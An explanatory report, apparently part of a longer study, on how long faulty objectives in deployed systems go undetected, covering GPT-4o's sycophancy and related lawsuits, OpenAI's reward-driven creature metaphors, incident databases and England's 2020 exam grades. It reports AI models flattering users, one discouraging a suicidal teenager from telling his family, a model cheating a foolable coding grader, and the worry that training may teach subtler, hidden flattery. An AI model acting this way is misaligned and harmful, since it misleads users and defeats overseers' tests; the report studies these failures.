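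OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most people on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that could still be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them began building their own versions. Business, enterprise and education customers kept the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

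### What the court records add

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

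More suits followed that autumn. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that on 3 February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 of them and paused them all until a trial judge took over. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency through, among other things, "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions".

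The cases have moved slowly since. In August 2026 the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

State governments have taken up the same argument. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and on 12 June a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company about its retention strategies and the sycophancy of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that they cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement.

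So far this litigation has produced allegations about flattery but no new dates. Florida's account of sycophancy rests on press reports, published research and OpenAI's public statements. Its claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people goes further than the evidence. The Times's sources say the company let usage figures override its own testers, but they don't describe anyone setting out to make ChatGPT flatter people. Internal documents could settle the question, and the subpoena may bring some out.

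### The lags for both versions

| | April version (HH) | March version (GG) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of deployment | 24 April 2025 | 21–31 March 2025 |
| Diagnosis | 28 April–2 May | 1 May–7 August |
| Detection lag | 4–8 days | 31–139 days |
| Public disclosure | 29 April–2 May | November 2025 |
| Disclosure lag | 0–4 days | 3–6 months |
| Correction | New prompt on 27 April, rollback by 29 April | New default model on 7 August, removal for most users on 13 February 2026 |
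| Correction lag | At most one day | 0–98 days to the new default, 190–288 days to the removal |

The dates for HH are firm. OpenAI made its first repair, a change to the prompt, slightly before it knew the cause. Users noticed the fault, and their complaints got the company to act. The explanation came from OpenAI's own staff, who had raised doubts before launch.

The diagnosis of GG is much less certain. By 1 May Altman had admitted that the recent updates were too flattering, but he did not connect this to a proxy. The thumbs data can't explain GG, because OpenAI added that signal only in April. OpenAI must have understood the problem reasonably well by 7 August, when it released a model that validated users less, so the diagnosis falls between 1 May and 7 August. The public learned of the link to usage figures in November from the Times, which relied on employees' accounts and not on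 data, so arguably no one has yet diagnosed GG in public.

The start date for GG may also be too late, given the emails in March. If the drift began with an earlier update, every lag measured from the start of deployment is too short.

### Promised changes and later measurements

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those with personality or reliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI had not expected this update to be noticeable and had said little about it, so it promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

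Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone to verify them. The company's promises also did not prevent another misdirected reward, which led later models to use creature metaphors often.

There is some evidence that flattery has fallen in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*), so the newer models score lower. It also means that paying customers could choose the most flattering model on offer for six months after OpenAI had replaced it as the default.

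It's harder to say what has happened at other companies, but Georgetown Law wrote in July 2025 that flattery was still a problem across the industry. Anthropic tested 266 misconceptions in 2023, such as the idea that only volcanoes form mountains, and showed that models trained to predict human preferences often favour a convincingly written answer that confirms a misconception over a correct one. Any developer that trains on human ratings faces the same pressure, and research cited by Georgetown Law suggests that flattery increases with model size.

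Florida's complaint also cites a 2025 study by Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, who tested chatbots including ChatGPT with the kind of proposals a troubled teenager might make. The chatbots supported dropping out of high school 40% of the time, and a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact 90% of the time. The conversations were scripted, but they show that agreement with bad ideas was not confined to one update.

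The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, which found that the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The right answer to many questions people ask a chatbot is yes, so the ratio is weak evidence of flattery unless someone checks which answers should have been no.

Better scores on sycophancy tests may not show that a model has stopped flattering people. Adler told Goldman that training a model not to flatter might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". OpenAI withdrew HH within days because its praise was absurd. A model that agreed with people more subtly could do well on the tests, and its users would have little reason to complain.

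## OpenAI's creature metaphors: a misdirected reward traced over several model versions

A year after withdrawing the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI traced another of the chatbot's habits to a reward signal, and published much more of the evidence. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this harmless habit to a reward meant for a single optional personality.

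ChatGPT lets users choose a style for its answers, and one option was called Nerdy. The system prompt for that style told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models with a reward signal designed to encourage this personality. The goal was a playful, nerdy style for users who chose it, and the proxy was the score from that signal.

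### Two words on a list

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. Users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more often.

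OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, and its account describes no search for a cause at that stage. It hasn't published the underlying counts, but a word can become nearly three times as common and still be rare. If "goblin" had appeared in four of every 100,000 answers, a 175% rise would bring it to 11.

A count like this covers only the words someone thought to include. OpenAI later discovered that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits too.

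### From a personality to its reward

GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), and the creatures multiplied again. Gizmodo reports that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI began a second analysis and found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

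$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

If the models had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

The Nerdy prompt could explain some of this, since it asks for playful language. But mentions also seemed to be rising from one model release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that relies on reward signals. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

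OpenAI has not said how much higher, but even a small advantage adds up if it persists. In an invented example, one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training multiplies that share by 1.1. After 30 rounds, the share is about 17 in 1,000.

Comparing answers to the same problem rules out the explanation that some problems tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the scores, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favored those other qualities. OpenAI could have checked by swapping the word for another in otherwise identical answers, but it reports no such test. The habit would spread either way, since training makes the whole answer more likely, including the word.

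### How the habit got out

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared in answers without it. To find out why, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so if the Nerdy rate doubled, the much lower rate without the prompt roughly doubled too. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so training that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

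The second route is through the training data. Engineers use some model-written answers as samples for later training, a step called supervised fine-tuning. If some of those samples mention goblins, the model learns to mention them in ordinary conversation, even without the Nerdy prompt. It then writes more answers about goblins, some of which can end up in the next set of samples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

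OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the two routes, such as training a model with the reward but without the reused answers. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on small open models. They trained a model on thousands of sample answers that all mentioned a goblin, either with a special system prompt, with no system prompt, or first one way and then the other. The table shows how often the model mentioned goblins after training.

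| Training on goblin answers | Under the special prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the special prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the model learned the habit only under the special prompt, it rarely mentioned goblins elsewhere. But if it had already learned the habit in ordinary conversation, further training under the special prompt raised mentions under the other prompts too, from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's account of the loop, in which reused answers bring goblins into ordinary conversation, and a reward given under one prompt then strengthens the habit both there and under that prompt.

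The first row is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that mentions rose outside the Nerdy prompt during training. The results may differ because these models learned by imitation, while OpenAI's learned from rewards. In a separate test that did use rewards, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on coding problems whose grader it could fool. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to.

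The training prompt also matters. Across 120 trained models, Zhao and colleagues found that a habit usually spread further if the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default. The correlation was 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how close the Nerdy prompt was to ChatGPT's default.

### Why the repair missed GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. Its notice, dated 17 March and copied in devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), said this would "simplify options and improve response quality" and did not mention goblins. Given the 66.7% figure, the change should have removed about two-thirds of the mentions if the people who lost the personality then got goblins at the average rate. OpenAI's chart shows a drop for GPT-5.4 at that point.

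The company also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes could only help models that OpenAI had yet to train, and GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 reached ChatGPT on 23 April, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس* (2026), the Urdu copy of its release log. That was seven weeks after GPT-5.4. The new model never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so the habit no longer depended on the personality that had started it.

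Overlapping training runs can delay a repair. For example, a hypothetical company releases a model every seven weeks and trains each one for 14 weeks. If it finds a fault in its rewards two weeks after a release, the next two models are already in training, so the first model without the fault comes out 19 weeks after the discovery. The company could release a repaired model sooner by repeating part of the training for the models in progress, but that takes time and computing power. OpenAI doesn't report doing this for GPT-5.5, and removing goblin metaphors would hardly have justified it.

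OpenAI knew about the problem before it released GPT-5.5, because employees testing the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something much more like a goblin.

OpenAI worked around the problem with a line in the instructions that Codex gives the model. The line, as quoted by Willison (2026), begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that the instructions run to more than 3,500 words and include this ban more than once.

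An instruction like this leaves the trained habit in place. OpenAI published a command that deletes the line, for users who wanted the creatures back. A prompt also doesn't always suppress a habit completely, which matters more when the habit is harmful. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept every harmful request, then added a prompt telling it to refuse them. The model still accepted 26.2%, though it had accepted none before the training.

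### From the symptom to the cause

OpenAI noticed the symptom within weeks of launching GPT-5.1 on 12 November but took months to find the cause. It dates the first counts only to November, after the launch. It has not dated the audit of its rewards, which came between the release of GPT-5.4 on 5 March and the published account of 29 April. The table therefore gives ranges.

| Interval | Length |
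|---|---|
| Launch of GPT-5.1 to the first counts | At most 18 days |
| First counts to diagnosis | 95–168 days |
| Diagnosis to public account | 0–55 days |
| Diagnosis to the end of the Nerdy personality | At most 12 days |

The detection lag is 113 to 168 days from the launch of GPT-5.1. If OpenAI dropped the personality because of the audit, it had diagnosed the problem by 17 March, and the range narrows to 113–125 days. The lag could be longer than either range, because OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

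For most of this time, OpenAI doesn't appear to have been investigating. The second analysis took at most eight weeks, and possibly less than two. A breakdown by personality might have revealed the link in November, but OpenAI has not published one for that month. By 11 March, less than a week into the investigation, the company had withdrawn GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT.

Users complained first, but about an overfamiliar tone. The safety researcher singled out the goblin metaphors. Users and employees then both reported that these had become more common in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's staff diagnosed the cause from data that only they had.

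Outsiders may have hastened the publication. OpenAI had published the Codex instructions in the tool's open source code. On 28 April the academic Ethan Mollick, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, reasoned that system prompts are usually short, so without the ban the model would presumably mention goblins a lot. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

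### If the habit had not been a word

OpenAI relied on word searches at almost every step of the investigation. It used them to measure the rise in creature metaphors, find the personality responsible, sort the training answers into two groups, follow the habit through training and filter the data.

Even then it needed some judgment. Most mentions of frogs in the data, for example, turned out to be legitimate. For this reason, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), who review such habits in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose reporting both the share of answers that contain a phrase and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. They point out that flattery needs different evidence, because someone has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

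A company checking millions of answers for flattery would have to use another AI model, which makes mistakes. In an invented example, 500 of every 100,000 answers are flattering, and the grader is right 95% of the time on both flattering and other answers. It correctly flags 475 flattering answers and wrongly flags 4,975 others, for a total of 5,450. If flattery then rises by 175%, as "goblin" did, to 1,375 answers, the grader flags about 6,240, an increase of only 14%. The company could correct for this if it had measured the grader's error rate against careful human judgments. But a 14% rise in an imperfect measure is even easier to dismiss than the figure OpenAI set aside in November.

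Anthropic has tried to measure flattery directly. Wu and colleagues report that it ran about 4,000 automated investigations on each of two models and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The newer model averaged 1.60 and the older one 1.77. These scores can rank the two models, but unlike a count of the word "goblin", they don't show how often users encounter the behavior in ordinary conversations.

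Filtering would also be harder. A company can delete every sample containing "goblin", but Wu and colleagues warn that banning phrases can change a model's wording without changing its judgments.

In a flattery experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model under a special prompt on 1,000 conversations in which a user proposed a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the model confirmed it with praise. Because no sample endorsed a wrong answer, even a careful reader might have found nothing to delete. After training, the model confirmed wrong answers 67.1% of the time under that prompt and 46.1% of the time under others, though it may have confirmed some wrong answers before training too. The goblin habit, taught the same way, had reached only 0.4% under other prompts.

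## What larger collections of incidents show about delay and discovery

The detection lags in the cases so far range from a few days, for the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, to more than 16 years, for Optum's cost score. Those for Facebook's ranking score, YouTube's recommendations, Epic's sepsis warning, Rotterdam's fraud model and OpenAI's creature metaphors lie in between, and the lag for using arrests as a stand-in for crime is still open. These cases all left enough documents to date them, which most faults don't, so they may be a poor guide to how long a bad objective usually lasts. Researchers have compiled several larger collections of AI failures that offer a rough check.

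### Forty systems that people tried to stop

Johnson and colleagues studied how harmful algorithms come to be abandoned. They started with cases they knew from research, read every incident posted before 2024 in three public databases, and asked activists and other academics for more. Most of these cases came from the US and Europe, so they also searched for cases elsewhere. They chose 40 cases in which someone had called for the system's withdrawal, covering a range of fields and with enough public material for a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new themes.

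For each system they recorded the time from release to the start of critique. Counting the entries in their *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* gives this:

| Time from release to first critique | All systems | Chatbots | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a month | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| One month to a year | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Over a year | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Unknown | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Never deployed | 5 | 0 | 0 |
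| Total | 40 | 4 | 5 |

Nearly half of the 30 systems with a known time to first criticism ran for more than a year before being criticized. Such criticism is more like a warning than a diagnosis, so times to detection would be longer.

The contrast between chatbots and health care rests on nine systems, but it fits what Johnson and colleagues found across the whole set. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organizations used on people who might not know the system existed. People notice when a chatbot insults them, but patients can't see that a score has passed them over. The slow exception among the chatbots was Tessa, the eating-disorder association's bot. An activist exposed its dieting advice by posting screenshots five days after a news report that the association had dismissed its helpline staff and would send people to the bot instead. Anyone could have tested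 the bot earlier, but people seem to have lacked a reason to.

Some of the entries look wrong. The database puts Takaful, Jordan's cash-benefit algorithm, in the under-a-year group, but the researchers' own timeline dates the discovery of harm to 29 months after its release. VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, is in the same group, although Spain deployed it in 2007 and the outside audit described in its entry appeared in 2022. Both systems may have had earlier critics. If not, 16 of the 30 systems ran for over a year before anyone discovered the harm. The entry for Epic's sepsis score lists it as never deployed but also gives a deployment year.

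A bigger difficulty is that many of the 40 cases do not involve a proxy. Eleven concern facial recognition, where the usual objection was to the surveillance itself. Critics of Uganda's traffic cameras objected within a month of release, without needing data. Microsoft's Tay turned offensive within a day because users deliberately made it so.

The clearest mismatches between measure and goal in the set are probably the cost score, Epic's score, the ratings of Houston teachers by their students' test results, and England's 2020 exam grades. The first two drew criticism after more than a year, the Houston ratings within a year, and England's grades within days.

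### England's exam grades

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. Students were to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Ofqual, England's exam regulator, could not observe this true objective because nobody would sit the exams.

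The proxy was a calculated grade. The four nations of the UK used broadly similar methods, which combined teachers' predicted grades, schools' rankings of their students, and past attainment, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. The government had told Ofqual to maintain standards from year to year as far as possible. Shortly before the results came out, Ofqual (2020) said they would be similar to 2019's, with an average rise of about 2% at A level, the exams that decide university places, and about 1% at GCSE, which students take at 16.

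National totals can look right when individual grades are wrong, as in this invented and much simplified example. In one school, usually one chemistry student a year gets an A. This year three would have earned an A, but the model gives the top-ranked student an A and the next two a B. Another school usually gets five As in chemistry. Only three students there would have earned one this year, but the model awards five. The two schools together get six As, the same number their students would have earned, but four students have the wrong grade.

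Ofqual's figures for different social groups are useful evidence about those groups, but they also don't show whether any one student's grade was right. In *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), the gaps between teachers' grades and calculated ones were similar across groups overall. At the top grades the gaps were larger for better-off students, and at the lower grades the trend reversed.

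On 14 August, the day after A-level results came out, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked the statistics regulator to review the models. Students protested in the streets. Within a week of the results, the authorities abandoned the calculated grades because of "significant inconsistencies", in the words of the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review*. Students received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

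The discovery was fast for several reasons, none of which applied to Rotterdam's welfare recipients. Students all got their results at the same time, had a good idea of what to expect, and could compare notes with classmates who had the same complaint. Ofqual had also published a long technical account of the model, so critics could argue about how it worked.

But the evidence was weaker than the speed suggests. Students could show that their grades differed from their teachers' predictions, but not what grades they would have earned in an exam. The fix also replaced one proxy with another. Taking the higher of two grades can only raise results, and Ofqual's calculated grades were already slightly higher than 2019's.

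Unusually, the repair reached people the system had already assessed. In most cases where an owner abandoned a deployed system, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the owner had reviewed its past decisions.

### Who finds the faults

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) has the largest count of who finds AI failures. It covers 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, selected from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. The selection excludes deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance. The owner's internal monitoring detected the problem in only 24 of the 480 incidents (5.0%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court proceedings revealed the other 456.

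Software did much of the classification by searching the reports for keywords and reading the database's labels, and the researchers leave a comparison with expert judgement to future work. They emphasize that 87.5% of incidents found by monitoring showed full or partial evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires, compared with 5.3% of other incidents. I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because the classification of that evidence depended partly on how the incident was discovered.

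The 5% has a different weakness. Mumtaz and colleagues admit that companies probably find and fix many problems before anyone outside notices, and that the database under-represents these. A company that repairs a fault it found in its own logs usually has no reason to announce it, so no reporter writes about it and no editor adds a record. An outsider who finds the same fault often has to publicize it to get it fixed.

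The size of this effect is easy to work out in principle. Suppose companies find $I$ faults themselves and outsiders find $E$. Let $p$ be the chance that a fault found inside reaches the database and $q$ the chance for one found outside. The database then holds $pI$ of the first kind and $qE$ of the second, and since $24/456$ is $1/19$,

$$\frac{I}{E}=\frac{1}{19}\cdot\frac{q}{p}$$

If company and outside discoveries are equally likely to become public, companies found only 5% of all the faults that anyone found. If outside discoveries are 19 times as likely to become public, companies found half, and at 50 times, they found 72%. Nobody has measured this ratio, $q/p$, but 19 doesn't seem too high to me for a fault that a company can repair in an afternoon.

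News reports can also credit the wrong people with a discovery. Facebook's own researchers found the evidence against its ranking score, but the public learned of it from a leak, so someone classifying the case from the first headlines could easily have credited journalists.

By contrast, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of company records on generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Most of these incidents were probably outages and errors, which set off alarms. A ranking formula that optimizes the wrong measure sets off no alarm if it is working as designed, so monitors probably catch a much smaller share of such cases.

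There is also good evidence that internal checks miss things users see. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, then learned after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. Twitter tested its image-cropping tool for bias before using it, but users still found that it tended to crop out Black faces. In both cases the fault was visible in a single picture. Users of the travel site Booking.com could also see the hotel scores, and they examined the rating formula after noticing that the scores didn't match their expectations.

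Companies can find a fault without disclosing it, and they rarely tell the public. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the companies involved reported 33 (1.7%) in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those filings exist to inform investors, so the figure is weak evidence of what the companies knew.

### Missing dates, late reports and near-misses

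Measuring a detection lag requires a start date, which the incident databases often lack. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents they collected. Where a source gave only a year, they used 1 January, which tends to lengthen the measured delay between the harm and its entry in a database.

The delay also varies widely with the kind of failure. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mean delay of 170 days between event and report for self-driving cars, and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. A few very late reports can pull a mean far above a median, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, it makes little sense to apply one average delay to all AI incidents.

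The same researchers could test a news-based collection against a nearly complete record, because California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports. The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't improve the match much. The two sources couldn't be expected to match exactly, since the database also covers other places and includes crashes of Teslas under human supervision. But crashes on public streets are conspicuous, and if press coverage tracks them this badly, it is unlikely to do better with a hospital's risk score.

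Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about news-based databases in general in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. These databases record only a fraction of the harm, favour sudden and dramatic events reported in English, and under-represent harm that is slow and spread thinly over many people. Most proxy gaps cause this slow, thinly spread harm. The cost score harmed patients gradually, and because the damage was spread across millions of them, none had a story to tell a reporter.

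Incident counts can also mislead because one record may cover one person or a whole population. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few drew on statements about large numbers of users.

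These collections contain almost no near-misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Other high-risk industries routinely collect them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. The most useful near-misses for studying proxies would be bad objectives that a company caught in a trial. One of the few on record is the Bing bug that raised revenue by making search results worse, and outsiders know about it because Microsoft's engineers chose to write it up.

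New reporting rules may not make the dates of incidents clear. The European Commission's template for serious incidents has fields for when an incident started, ended and was detected, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define these terms. The end could be the day the owner repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. Detection is just as ambiguous, which is why the detection lag for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 has such a wide range.

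These omissions distort the known lags in opposite directions. Counting the faults that companies catch in a week and repair quietly would shorten the typical lag, while counting the faults that nobody has found would lengthen it. Published cases come mostly from between these extremes, where a fault lasted long enough to do visible harm and somebody eventually had the data or the patience to explain it. The seven cases are typical of that group, in which lags range from days to decades. These collections can't show whether the seven are typical of misspecified objectives in general, because they don't reveal how many faults were repaired quietly or never found.

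## The seven cases compared

The seven cases fill ten rows of the table because YouTube used two faulty proxies in turn, Broward County and Rotterdam used unrelated scores, and OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o but kept another that also flattered people. The dates in the YouTube watch-time row are for the promotion of conspiracy videos, and those in the COMPAS row are for the use of arrests as a stand-in for crime. Only warnings from the start of deployment onward count. Most of the corrections were partial.

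| Case | Proxy, and the objective it stood for | Start | First warning in use | Diagnosis | Public disclosure | First correction | Lags: detection; disclosure; correction | Who noticed first; who got the owner to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranking | MSI points, for closer ties and well-being | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | November 2018–April 2019 | September 2021 | Spring 2020, partial | 10–15 months; 29–34 months; 11–18 months | Users and a publisher; Facebook's staff |
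| YouTube, clicks | Clicks, for videos people want to watch | 2008 or later | Undated | 2011 | March 2012 | March 2012 | At most 4 years; 3–14 months; 3–14 months | Viewers; YouTube's staff |
| YouTube, watch time | Time watched, for satisfied viewers | March 2012 | 2015 | 2016–April 2018 | 2016–April 2018 | January 2019 | 46–73 months; none; 9–36 months | YouTube's staff; unclear |
| Optum's cost score | Next year's spending, for complex health needs | September 2002 | A few years before 2019 | January 2019 | January 2019 | By November 2022, partial | 196 months (range 86–216); none; at most 46 months | Staff at a customer; academics |
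| Epic's sepsis score | Billing codes, for early warning of sepsis | 2017, perhaps 2015 or 2018 | 2020 | June 2021 | June 2021 | August–November 2022, partial | 42–53 months (range 32–77); none; 14–17 months | Ward staff; probably academics |
| COMPAS in Broward County | Rearrest, for new offences | May 2008 | May 2016 | None | None | None | Open, at least 156 months | Journalists, then academics; nobody |
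| Rotterdam's fraud model | Results of past investigations, for finding fraud | 2017 | 2021 | March 2023 | March 2023 | 2021, model paused | 63–74 months; none; repaired 15–26 months before diagnosis | Auditors; auditors |
| GPT-4o, April version | Reward that included thumbs-up data, for help without flattery | 24 April 2025 | 24–25 April 2025 | 28 April–2 May 2025 | 29 April–2 May 2025 | 27–29 April 2025 | 4–8 days; 0–4 days; at most 1 day | Users; users |
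| GPT-4o, March version | Probably users' preferences and return rate, for the same goal | 21–31 March 2025 | March 2025 | 1 May–7 August 2025 | November 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 31–139 days; 3–6 months; 0–98 days | Users; OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI's creature metaphors | Score from the Nerdy reward, for a playful style | 12 November 2025 | November 2025 | March–April 2026 | 29 April 2026 | Mid-March 2026, partial | 113–168 days; 0–55 days; at most 12 days | Users and a safety researcher; OpenAI's staff |

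### Why some faults surfaced sooner

Four features might explain the differences: whether the people affected could see and judge the output, whether the change was sudden, who held data on both the proxy and the outcome, and whether the proxy also earned the owner money. The next table lists these features alongside the time from the start of deployment to the first warning.

| Case | Start to first warning | Could people see it and judge it? | How did it change? | Who held both kinds of data? | Did the proxy serve revenue? |
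|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranking | 5–7 months | Partly | Sudden switch, gradual effects | Facebook, in part | Yes |
| YouTube, clicks | Unknown | Yes | Gradual | YouTube | Less than watch time |
| YouTube, watch time | 34–45 months | Single videos only | Sudden switch, gradual effects | YouTube, once it ran surveys | Yes |
| Optum's cost score | Probably over 10 years | No | No visible change | Optum and some hospitals | Indirectly |
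| Epic's sepsis score | 2–3½ years | Alerts, but not missed cases | No visible change | Hospitals | No |
| COMPAS | 96 months | Not the pattern of errors | No visible change | Nobody | No |
| Rotterdam's model | 37–59 months | No | No visible change | Nobody | No |
| GPT-4o, April | A day at most | Yes | Sudden | OpenAI | Yes |
| GPT-4o, March | Almost at once | Yes, but many liked it | Probably gradual | OpenAI | Yes |
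| Creature metaphors | At most 18 days | Yes | Gradual | OpenAI | No |

Faults that people could judge for themselves drew warnings sooner. In all three OpenAI rows, users wrote to the company or complained within three weeks, and Facebook's users told the company within about half a year that their feeds had got worse. Warnings about the four scores that hospitals, courts and welfare offices applied to people took between two years and more than ten. Some earlier complaints probably went unrecorded, especially on hospital wards, but they would have to be years earlier to change the order.

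YouTube doesn't fit the pattern, because viewers could see every video it recommended, yet the first sign of trouble with watch time dates from 2015. Each person saw only their own homepage, and people who enjoyed flat-earth videos had no reason to complain about them. The row for clicks is also odd, because misleading thumbnails annoy people within seconds. A YouTube employee quoted by Social Media Today said that much of the early feedback was about home feeds full of "sensational or off-putting videos", but YouTube may still have taken as long as four years to identify the fault.

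The cause of a fault can also take much longer to find than the fault itself. OpenAI had counted its model's mentions of goblins within 18 days but took at least 113 days to find the reward that caused them.

The two versions of GPT-4o are the best evidence that sudden changes are easier to catch. They had the same owner, the same users and the same kinds of data, and came out a month apart. OpenAI diagnosed the sudden change in the April version within days, but took between one and four and a half months to diagnose the drift in the other. The April version also flattered people more, so its problem may have been easier to catch because the change was larger, rather than because it was sudden.

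Facebook and YouTube both changed their rankings in one announced step, and neither diagnosis was quick. At Facebook, the harm developed more slowly than the switch because publishers and political parties had to learn what the new score rewarded. BuzzFeed's Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", according to Hagey and Horwitz. If "sudden" describes the effect on users rather than the company's decision, both cases fit the explanation. That definition comes from looking at the exceptions, though, so only new cases could test it.

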